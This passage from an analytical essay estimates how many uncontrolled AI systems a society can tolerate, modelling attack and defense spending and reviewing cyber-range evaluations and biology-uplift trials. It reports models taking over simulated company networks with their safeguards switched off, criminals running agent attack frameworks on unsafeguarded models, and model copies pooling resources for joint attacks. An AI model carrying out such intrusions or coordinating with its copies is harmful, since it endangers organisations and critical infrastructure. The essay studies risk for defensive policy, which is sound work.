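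The models are very simple. Each has a single round, and the software model assumes that nobody adds new vulnerabilities during the search. It also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent, which probably makes defense look worse than it is. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may tend to find the same holes, and an attacker gains nothing from a hole the defender has already patched. Even so, the pattern is a good reason not to assume that N* will stay the same when AI makes everyone more capable. Whether N* rises or falls depends on how close defenders are to covering everything.

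### A floor under the chance of success

Some targets may remain vulnerable however much the world spends on defense. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* objects that Garfinkel and Dafoe's reasoning assumes defenders respond to growing threats, when many firms don't. The paper cites a UK government finding that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication.

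If 5 percent of targets have no useful defense, an attacker who picks a target blindly succeeds at least 5 percent of the time. With the earlier inputs,

N* ≤ 0.01 / (0.01 × 0.05) = 20

at any level of spending. In practice N* stays below 20, because some attacks on the other targets succeed too. With $10 million protecting each of those, *s* is about 0.14 overall and N* about 7. Doubling the protection to $20 million raises N* only to about 10, and even $1 billion per target leaves it just short of 20. An attacker who can recognize the open targets lowers N* further. The only way to raise the limit is to extend the defense to the targets it has missed.

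A steady supply of new weaknesses can also create a floor. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies defenders who protect an AI system by repeatedly finding attacks that work and repairing the holes. The defender eventually stops every attack if there are finitely many possible attacks, testing always has some minimum chance of finding each one that still works, repairs are effective, and later updates don't undo them. With 1,000 possible attacks and a 5 percent chance of finding each one per round, 231 rounds are enough to stop them all with 99 percent confidence.

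The guarantee is much weaker if the set of possible attacks keeps growing, for example because the system accepts longer inputs or gains new tools. The defender eventually stops any particular attack, but there may always be another that works. A record of fixing every known problem is therefore poor evidence that *s* is close to zero. This doesn't by itself imply a floor of 5 percent or any other figure, since an attacker still has to find a working attack before the defender does.

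### Copies that act together

The formula treats each system as a separate attacker. This is questionable for copies of one model, because they have the same weights and may behave similarly. One person can also run many copies.

Suppose the eleven systems from the worked example pool their money and attack together, as often as one of them would have attacked alone. They spend $11 million against the target's $10 million, so *s* rises to 11/21, or 0.52. The yearly risk is 0.01 × 0.52, or about 0.5 percent, compared with 1 percent if they attacked separately. Pooling roughly halves the risk because attacks become eleven times rarer but only about six times as likely to succeed.

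However, the single attack is eleven times as large, and if the damage from a successful attack grows in proportion, the expected damage per year is nearly six times what it was. The pooled systems might also attack more often. If they make as many joint attempts as they would have made separate ones, the yearly risk is nearly 6 percent.

The result also depends on the ratio form of the contest function. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* compares this form with one based on the difference between the two sides' efforts, which gives an S-shaped curve. The difference form suits defenses that stop almost every attack below some threshold and fail above it, such as a hospital system that copes with a hundred patients and collapses at a thousand. Suppose the threshold is $10 million, where an attack succeeds half the time, and each additional $1 million multiplies the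 attacker's odds by about 2.7. A lone system with $1 million then succeeds about once in 8,000 attempts, so eleven systems that each attack separately once a century cause a catastrophe about once in 74,000 years. If they pool their money for one joint attack a century, each attempt has a 73 percent chance of success, and the expected wait falls to about 140 years.

Counting systems one by one can be slightly too pessimistic or far too optimistic, depending on the defense. When a defense has a threshold, it's safer to count the resources one attacker could pool than to count copies. Pooling has limits, because copies of the same model will probably find many of the same holes.

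### Attackers respond to defense

If governments double spending on each target's defense from $10 million to $20 million, N* rises from 11 to 21. If attackers then double their own spending, N* falls back to 11. *The Adversarial Discount* gives a reason to expect some such response. In its model, attack AI wears down existing defenses, so an attacker gains more from investing in AI when there is more defense. A should therefore be the amount attackers will spend after seeing the new defense.

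Better defense can also deter people from attacking. If it halves *s* and leads half of the would-be attackers to give up, N* quadruples, from 11 to 44. Majumdar and Chavan model deterrence as a game in which the defender commits to a level of protection and the attacker then decides how hard to search for a way in. They calculate the cheapest protection that would deter the attacker, and find that it can cost more than the losses it would prevent. A defender that counts only its own losses may then reasonably tolerate some attacks. This may not be the best choice for society, because a firm's losses usually leave out much of the harm to everyone else.

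Threats of punishment also lower *a*, but they don't deter everyone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that it's difficult to retaliate against suicide terrorists. The main way to reduce their attempts is to convince them that they will fail.

Past attempt rates need some caution too. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that cyberattacks have been rare relative to the number of vulnerable firms because skilled attackers are scarce, many of them can earn a good living legally, and police sometimes catch the rest. AI can do the work of the missing experts. It might also make attackers harder to identify, since investigators have relied partly on the habits that human attackers reveal in their code. An attempt rate taken from the years before capable AI is thus probably too low for cyberattacks, even if nobody's motives have changed. (Attackers can also switch to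 a different kind of attack altogether, which a calculation for a single kind can't capture.)

### Harms that a society can recover from

A limit on the yearly chance of catastrophe makes little sense for harms like ransomware, which happen all the time and which societies survive. There it's better to limit the expected loss. If L is the average loss from a successful attack and B is the yearly loss that a society will accept, then

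N* = B / (a × s × L)

Suppose each system makes one ransomware attempt a year, a tenth of attempts succeed, and each success costs $50 million. A country willing to lose $1 billion a year can tolerate 200 systems.

Losses counted this way can also be weighed against benefits. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, does this for the release of open-weight models. Commey adds up the benefits of each release policy over time, subtracts the expected harm, and subtracts a separate one-time penalty for losses from being unable to recall the weights. Commey also separates sophisticated attackers, who can often get a similar model elsewhere, from opportunistic ones, who mostly depend on easy public access. This distinction is useful for estimating N*, because withholding a model does little to reduce the number of systems held by people who would soon have an equivalent anyway.

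Commey's results are sensitive to the ranges assumed for the inputs. Keeping the model under the developer's control was the best policy in 18 percent of 2,048 combinations of assumed values. That share fell to 8 percent with narrower ranges and rose to 32 percent with wider ones. Commey stresses that these percentages aren't probabilities. The choice of ranges is also a judgment that needs justification.

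A risk limit is still needed even with the separate term for irreversible loss, because an expected-loss calculation treats a one in a million chance of losing $1 quadrillion the same as a certain loss of $1 billion, although a society could recover only from the smaller loss. If the same systems can commit ransomware attacks and cause a catastrophe, both limits apply, and the lower one sets how many systems can be tolerated. In these examples, the limit is 200 systems for ransomware and eleven for catastrophe, so the country could tolerate only eleven.

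## Estimating the balance in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is the easiest field in which to measure AI attacks because researchers can build a fake company network, let a model attack it and count how often it succeeds, which they can't do with a pandemic. In 2026, tests like this showed that attacks were quickly becoming much cheaper, but they showed much less about defense because nobody was watching the networks or responding to the attacks.

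An attack starts with a flaw, which may be a programming mistake or a leaked password. The attacker uses it to get in, then spreads from the first machine to the ones that matter. Defenders try to detect the intruder, patch the flaw and recover what the attack damaged. AI makes almost all of this work easier, but it helps with some steps more than others.

### What AI makes cheaper at each stage

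AI makes flaws easier to find for both attackers and defenders, because they run much the same search. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of British intelligence that advises the country on computer security, found hundreds of potential issues in a pilot that used leading AI models to search government code for flaws, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. In autumn 2026, AI also helped people find two critical flaws in a programming language vital to 70 percent of the world's websites, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. Who finds such a flaw first matters a great deal, because one patch can protect every site that installs it, but attackers may be able to get into all of those sites if they find the flaw before it is patched.

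Most attackers don't need a new flaw, though. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 88 percent of incidents among large organizations began in one of four familiar ways: weaknesses in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and weaknesses in remote-access services. AI lets an attacker check thousands of organizations for such openings with little effort. An organization can check itself just as easily, but it then has to fix what it finds.

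Turning a known flaw into a working attack used to take one of the few people with the skill to do it. AI probably helps attackers most, relative to defenders, at this stage. A working attack helps defenders somewhat, because it proves that a bug report deserves attention, but they can patch the flaw without one.

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular measured this skill on real software and hardware. It compared GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate on easy challenges rose from 14 percent with Sol to 63 percent with Astra. It rose from 15 to 30 percent on medium challenges and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "elite". Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are at best a loose guide to difficulty. OpenAI makes the stronger claim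 that a suitably equipped Astra can, without human direction, find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them.

Spreading through a network takes persistence more than brilliance, and AI can keep trying for a long time. Defenders can make this stage harder by dividing the network so that one stolen account doesn't give access to everything. They only have to do this once, and every later intruder has to get past the divisions.

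In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, Withers (2025) concludes that AI had, on balance, helped defenders up to 2025. Defenders have long used AI to detect malware, and Withers describes how they came to depend on machine learning because malware could disguise itself. By 2018, up to 94 percent of the malware they discovered could change its own code while still doing the same harm, so a tool that only recognized known code would miss much of it.

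Most of the remaining work in patching is installation. AI can help write a patch quickly, but each organization still has to test it, schedule it and sometimes shut down a machine to apply it. AI probably helps least with recovery. It may help work out what an attacker changed, but it can't restore data that wasn't backed up.

### What the simulated attacks found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models by having them attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates the network of a small, weakly defended company. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours.

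In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected organizations could use, became the first model to complete all 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI allowed each run up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write), and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. In tests that AISI published in May, Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It had failed that test in April, but only because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

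AISI then spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", with the security company SpecterOps. It imitates a firm that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate zones for the firm's main systems, management and research, as well as a dedicated workstation for administrators and automatic protection on its machines. Earlier ranges had a weak path for models to find, but AISI planted none in this one. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but in December it announced that two had.

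| Simulated network | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
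| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The May figures come from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), and the December figures from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). With ten runs each, luck could easily explain the difference between three and six completed attacks, but it can't explain the change from no successes on Zero Energy to 23 out of 23.

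Successful runs also became faster and cheaper. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost is about what an experienced security consultant might charge for an hour.

The ratio of $168 to the cost of five months of expert work would be a poor measure of the offense-defense balance. The five months went into designing a test as well as securing a network, and a company can use its defenses against many attackers over several years. The $168 also leaves out whatever an attacker would have to spend on finding a target and obtaining a model without safeguards.

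Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and a built-in Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation. The machines also lacked patches from September 2026 onward. The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that most companies have. Software on the machines could block some attacks automatically, but there was no security team to notice the intruder and respond.

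AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without any passwords. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, stresses the difference between breaking into a network and starting inside it. That's a fair criticism of the test, and AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version. The mistake is also relevant to defense, because specialists spent months securing a small network and still left an opening that their own review missed. An ordinary company with a much larger network has probably left several.

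Other features of the test made the models look weaker than they might be in practice. AISI thinks better software around the model, a bigger budget or a person steering it could improve the results.

The twelve runs also covered only one network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all of them, which shows that it can beat that network fairly reliably. But estimating N* requires the chance of success across all the networks that attackers might choose, and more runs on the same network wouldn't provide that.

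### The NCSC's reading of the result

Alongside AISI's assessment, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which Peter Haigh, the agency's deputy chief technology officer, writes that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as saying that the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organization, and provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

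Haigh expects that defenders could detect such attacks, but detection helps only if they react in time. Judging roughly from the run times, a team that spotted GPT-6.2 Astra at the start and cut it off within five hours would have stopped all 12 runs. If the team took 16 hours, about half of the runs would already have succeeded. Against GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released only about two months earlier, 16 hours would usually have been enough, so companies without security staff on weekends now have a problem they didn't have in the summer.

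Haigh advises organizations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. AISI's measurements support this advice. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. At the slower rate, task length nearly triples in a year, and at the faster rate it grows almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends.

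### Why defenders can't simply run the same AI

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that AI will shift the balance between attackers and defenders, at least for now, even if both can use the same models. Martin (2026) reports his reasoning in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

Attackers know when they have succeeded, because the malicious program runs or reports back to them. That clear signal suits automated tools, which can keep trying until they get it. Defenders often have no such signal. If a company adds a firewall rule and nothing bad happens, the rule may have stopped an attack, or nobody may have attacked.

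Mistakes also do more harm to defenders. An attacker who fails usually loses only the effort, but a defender acts on live systems that the organization depends on. A patch can take down the connection that employees use to work from home, which is roughly what an attacker might have wanted. Chismon remarks that some board members would see little difference between the two. He therefore thinks a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which limits those actions to human speed.

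A clear signal of success also helps during training. Withers points out that a computer can often grade huge numbers of attempts to find and exploit flaws, which gives developers good material for improving their models. Models may therefore improve faster at attacking than at running a secure network, even if no developer intends that.

Chismon's argument is strong for live systems, but it applies much less to software that nobody is using yet. A developer can have AI search new code for flaws, try a repair and run thousands of tests without interrupting any customer. The developer also gets clear feedback, because a known attack either still works after the repair or doesn't. AI should therefore help defense most before software ships and least on systems that operators are afraid to restart, such as an old hospital system.

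Some defensive actions on live systems are also easy to undo. The NCSC suggests judging automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By those criteria, it seems reasonable to let AI disconnect one suspicious laptop for an hour, but not to let it rewrite the rules for a whole power company. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk work such as summarizing threat intelligence, and says that making autonomous defense safe enough to deploy remains unsolved.

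### What defenders have that attackers lack

Defenders also have advantages. Lohn collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favors defense and nine that it favors offense. The arguments for defense include that defenders decide how their network is laid out and can watch what happens on it, that attacks take time, that an intruder may have to get through several layers of protection, and that defenders outnumber attackers.

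The models that attacked Zero Energy had to work out what was on the network and how its parts connected. A company's own AI could start with a map of the network, every configuration file and permission to look anywhere. A defender with the same model and budget as the attacker should find many holes sooner. AISI's tests don't measure this advantage, because no AI was working for the defense.

In practice, though, many organizations don't have a map of their own systems. Haigh's advice includes keeping track of which systems face the internet and who owns them, which suggests that many organizations don't already know. An outsider who scans a company from the internet may have a better list of its exposed machines than the company does.

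Defenders can also get access to new models first. A developer can offer a model to software makers and infrastructure operators before criminals can get a version without safeguards. Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's abilities during 2027, which would end the head start for those abilities. The head start lowers the chance of a successful attack only to the extent that defenders fix weaknesses before it ends.

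Software makers issued patches at record rates in the summer of 2026, which is good evidence that defenders were using AI. But a patch protects a system only after someone installs it. Haigh wants organizations to patch exposed systems within hours, while most British businesses don't have a policy of patching even within two weeks.

Haigh's advice also conflicts somewhat with Chismon's warning. An organization that installs every patch within hours has less time to test it, so it will break its own systems more often. Whether faster patching is worth the extra breakage depends on how quickly attackers start using a newly announced flaw. If they need a month, a week of testing adds little risk, but if AI lets them do it in a day, the organization is exposed to attack for most of that week. AI that tested patches faster would help with both problems, and it may be more worth developing than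 AI that finds yet more flaws.

Some machines will never get the patch. According to techUK, the British government's Cyber Action Plan of January 2026 puts outdated systems at around 28 percent of the government's technology. Haigh advises replacing or disconnecting any exposed system that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, and assuming until then that someone may already have broken in.

### Conditions that favor each side

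Withers argues that AI is not bound to favor either side, and names several conditions that could give attackers the advantage. One is the cost of running the best models. Most older security tools needed very little computing, so a company could run them on every machine it owned. If the best AI is expensive to run, defenders may not be able to afford it on every machine, while attackers only have to pay to use it against the targets they choose.

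Suppose a thorough AI search costs $1,000 per system and a company has 5,000 systems. Searching them all costs $5 million. An attacker who searches ten of them spends $10,000 and may need only one flaw. If the search instead costs $1 per system, the company can search everything for $5,000, and the attacker's choice of target hardly matters. The calculation also changes if the systems run the same software. If 100,000 companies use one program, its maker can spend $1 million searching it, or $10 per company.

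The 2026 tests support both parts of this argument. Mythos Preview kept getting further through The Last Ones as AISI let it spend more, so money buys better attacks. But the median cost of beating Zero Energy fell by about 60 percent from one Astra model to the next. An attack that only a rich government can afford this year may be cheap next year, and the defensive search that would have prevented it also gets cheaper. Defenders are worst off just after a new ability appears, when it still costs too much to use everywhere.

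Withers's next condition is full automation. Sophisticated operations have required months of planning and thousands of hours of labor, and Withers thinks this slowness partly explains why cyberattacks played a modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. If AI can carry out a whole attack at machine speed, an army could time cyberattacks to support an invasion. In September 2025, he wrote that AI systems were only beginning to be able to do this on their own. The Astra results make that description out of date, at least for small networks that nobody is watching.

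Finally, unreliable AI favors whoever can tolerate more mistakes. A criminal can accept a tool that fails nine times in ten or damages bystanders, but a water company can't. This point, which resembles Chismon's argument, suggests that defenders would gain more than attackers if AI became more reliable. A cheap, very reliable model that worked well on ordinary hardware could favor defense, even though it would also help attackers.

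### The spread of attack frameworks in autumn 2026

By late 2026 the argument rested on real-world use rather than simulations. Security professionals use "penetration testing" tools to attack a client's network with permission and report what they find. ARTEX and at least five similar frameworks automate this with a group of AI agents, and criminals had begun to use them too. They often combine the frameworks with open-weight models or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the security company Infrawatch tracked 10,848 services on 8,105 hosts running such frameworks.

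This number is useful because analysts rarely get a direct count of uncontrolled AI systems. But some of the hosts probably belong to legitimate testers, and Infrawatch may miss other hosts. A single host may also attack thousands of organizations or none. As it stands, the count fits better in the formula for losses that a society can recover from than in the formula for catastrophe, because nothing suggests that every host could carry out a catastrophic attack.

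The frameworks mostly exploit old weaknesses. The NCSC, which published advice about them on 24 November, found attackers getting in through default or leaked passwords, badly protected connections between programs, and misconfigured systems. The FBI has also highlighted the growing abuse of ARTEX and has since launched an effort called Countershift against attackers who use such tools.

In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin wrote on 22 September that patches had reached record levels but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC was reporting a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*.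 Organizations in several sectors had reported incidents, and some had lost services or suffered breaches. In early December, some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after what Engadget describes as an AI-powered hack.

Anyone who concluded in September that AI wasn't causing more attacks was right at the time, but that changed about two months later. The delay makes sense because people had to learn about the frameworks, find models to run them on and set up the hosts. The NCSC's description of the rise as "significant" is not a sound basis for calculating an annual growth rate, because it isn't a number and some of the rise may reflect victims paying more attention to AI.

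The case also shows that the spread of AI matters separately from its raw ability. Most of these attackers had nothing like Astra, and they didn't discover new flaws. But according to the NCSC, they could now attack faster and more persistently at low cost. Restricting only the most capable models would have done little to stop them.

Much of the defense is equally ordinary. The NCSC recommends taking services off the public internet, limiting how many requests one account can make, and placing tripwires where no legitimate user would go. The tripwires give early warning and waste the agents' time and budget. Many of these measures are cheap, but each organization has to set them up for itself, so they don't protect everyone the way a patch can.

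### Attempt rate, chance of success and harm

The attempt rate for ordinary crime has risen and could rise much further. Suppose a gang earns $50,000 from each successful break-in. If an attempt takes $10,000 of expert time, the gang breaks even when one attempt in five succeeds. If an attempt costs $168, it breaks even when about one in 300 succeeds. The attempt rate of a system that runs an attack framework may be better measured per day than per year.

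The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, of which 80 were nationally significant. That period ended just before the autumn rise, so these figures are a poor guide to 2027. One campaign shows how high the rate of attacks could go. The security company CrowdStrike says that Vapor Panda, a group with links to China, used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organizations in 11 days, or about 18 a day.

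The average success rate of attacks may fall even as the number of break-ins rises. As attempts become cheaper, attackers no longer limit themselves to targets where they expect to succeed. If 1,000 attempts a year succeed 10 percent of the time, there are 100 break-ins. If 100,000 attempts a year succeed 1 percent of the time, there are 1,000. Someone who looked only at the success rate would wrongly conclude that defense had improved tenfold.

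It's better to estimate the chance of a successful attack separately for each kind of target. An organization with leaked passwords and exposed old machines should expect cheap attacks to succeed eventually. A well-maintained network that nobody watches could probably hold out against most of the autumn's attackers, but perhaps not against Astra without its safeguards. No comparable measurement exists for a well-maintained network with a good security team, and this is the largest gap in the evidence. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords, and attackers will often use such methods even when they are capable of harder ones.

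The harm from most attacks is bounded. Malicious cyber activity costs British organizations almost $20 billion a year, according to the NCSC, and the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused more than $260 million in direct losses. The country recovers from losses of this size, so the limit on expected losses applies.

Critical infrastructure needs its own estimate. Cyberattacks cut off electricity to hundreds of thousands of people in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and an attack in December 2025 could have cut off power to 500,000 people in Poland if it had succeeded. Britain and the EU attribute the Polish attack to Russia's security service. The NCSC expects AI-assisted attacks on British infrastructure by 2028, probably including ransomware. Cost may matter less to the attempt rate here, because several governments have for years been able to attack a power grid and have mostly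 chosen not to. Lower costs matter more for criminals and terrorists, who previously couldn't carry out such attacks.

The chance that such an attempt becomes a catastrophe is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose an attacker has a 50 percent chance of entering a power company's office network, a 30 percent chance of getting from there to the equipment, and a 20 percent chance of doing so before anyone stops it. Suppose also that one outage in a thousand is bad enough to count as a catastrophe. These invented numbers give a chance of 3 in 100,000 per attempt. If AI raises the first two figures to 90 and 60 percent, the chance rises to about 11 in 100,000.

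The ranges measure only the first two figures. The last depends on spare parts, manual controls and how long hospitals can run on generators, but AI can raise it sharply without changing any of those. If one flaw lets an attacker shut down fifty power companies on the same night, they can't lend each other crews and electricity, and the chance of catastrophe might be 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000. With the other figures unchanged, the combined chance would be about 1 in 100 per attempt. For critical infrastructure, N* could therefore depend more on how many operators share a flaw, and how long they can keep going without their computers, than on another improvement in the models' hacking skills.

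## Estimating the balance in biology

Researchers cannot release pathogens to measure how often they start pandemics, so biology has no equivalent of AISI's simulated networks. The evidence comes from harmless laboratory tasks, exercises with expert teams and the history of natural epidemics. It suggests that a biological attack is still hard to carry out, even with AI, but that present defenses would do badly against a successful one.

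### Why many researchers think attack has the advantage

A pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect and identify it, develop a vaccine or treatment, manufacture enough of it and deliver it to whole populations. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei bases his pessimism about biological defense on this asymmetry. He expects much of the damage to occur before any response, unless the response is extremely fast.

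Suppose health authorities notice an outbreak when ten people have caught the disease, and the total doubles every five days. After 100 days the total has doubled 20 times, to about ten million. A real epidemic would probably slow down before then, because frightened people would stay at home. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international funder of vaccine research, aims to develop a vaccine against a new threat within 100 days. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months.

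Software defenders can send a finished patch to every machine within hours, but somebody has to make, ship and inject every dose of a vaccine, and each dose directly protects only one person. Amodei is therefore more hopeful that defense can keep up with attack in cybersecurity than in biology.

It's much harder to estimate what each side would have to spend. Amodei doesn't give the cost of an attack or of most of the defenses he recommends. Bengio and colleagues explain that part of this gap is deliberate, because researchers who study weapons development risk breaking national laws or treaties, some findings would be dangerous to publish, and governments often classify the relevant data.

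A cost ratio could also mislead. Suppose an attack costs $1 million and a good defense costs $50 billion a year. That 1:50,000 ratio makes defense look hopeless, but the same $50 billion works against every attacker and against natural outbreaks, and the protection from natural outbreaks might justify much of the spending even if nobody ever attacked. Money also can't make up for a vaccine that arrives six months late. So for biology it's more useful to know how soon a defense works and whom it covers than how much each side spends.

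### What AI supplies and what it doesn't

General-purpose AI can explain scattered technical information, adapt it to a particular user and help diagnose failed experiments. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Models can also pass on some of the practical know-how that people usually pick up in a laboratory, and can advise them over video as they work.

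Specialized biological models supply designs. One has generated the genome of a substantially modified virus, though that virus infects bacteria, not people. Many AI-generated designs fail when made and tested.

AI doesn't supply materials, equipment or trained hands. Some experts think the need for these would still stop most novices. To see how such bottlenecks limit AI's effect, suppose that one would-be attacker in ten obtains what the project needs, one in ten of those makes something that works, and one in ten of those manages to start an outbreak that keeps spreading. The chance of success is then 1 in 1,000. If AI triples only the second figure, the chance rises to 3 in 1,000. Even if AI made the second step certain, the chance would be only 1 in 100. But if AI tripled all three figures, the chance would be 27 in 1,000.

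So the balance in biology depends heavily on whether bottlenecks such as hands-on skill remain. AI agents can now operate some laboratory equipment, which may eventually make that skill less important.

The specialized models have also spread with few controls. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3 percent had any safeguards. In another study, 23 percent of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and most of those were fully open source. Few of these tools would count as uncontrolled capable systems on their own, because someone still has to turn a design into a working organism. They become more dangerous when a general-purpose model can run them for an inexperienced user.

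### The trial with 153 novices

Expert answers from an AI model don't necessarily help people succeed at laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* by randomly assigning 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet. The other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous requests) switched off.

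For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions. The judges didn't know which participants had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). That difference is well within chance. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant across all participants. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner.

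Hong and colleagues then pooled the results in a statistical model, an analysis they hadn't planned before the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a small reduction to more than a doubling, but probably not with a tenfold increase. N* would fall by 30 percent if the chance that an attack succeeds rose by a factor of 1.42, and by 62 percent if it rose by a factor of 2.62.

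The trial could easily have missed a real effect, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants with AI also got further through the intermediate steps, so more of them might have finished in a longer trial.

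These participants could use o3, the same model that had beaten most of the experts at troubleshooting. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and a novice can't easily tell when a recommendation is wrong. People who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells, although that may be partly because the people who needed the most help used it more.

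The results can't show how much a 2026 model would help the same novices, or how much any model would help a trained biologist. Hong and colleagues warn against using them as a worst-case estimate. Nor is 5 percent a novice attacker's chance of success, because a real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials that the trial provided, and combine the tasks into a complete project, which the trial didn't require.

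### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic has tested newer models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers novel weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* describes it as the point where AI can replace the extremely specialized experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need.

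According to the same summary, Claude Mythos Preview probably crossed CB-1. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 hadn't crossed CB-2, but it was less sure of this than it had been for earlier models and thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

It reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of an exercise where expert teams used the model on difficult research problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they couldn't have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model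 was very good at reviewing literature and analyzing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

These findings are compatible with Hong's. A model that helps an expert greatly by saving two weeks of reading may still not keep a novice from ruining the experiment. The benefit may not be limited to experts, though. According to Amodei, Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Doubling falls inside the interval from Hong's trial, and tripling falls somewhat outside it. Bengio and colleagues also describe one study that found AI helped substantially with tasks standing in for weapons acquisition, whereas earlier studies had found little or no help.

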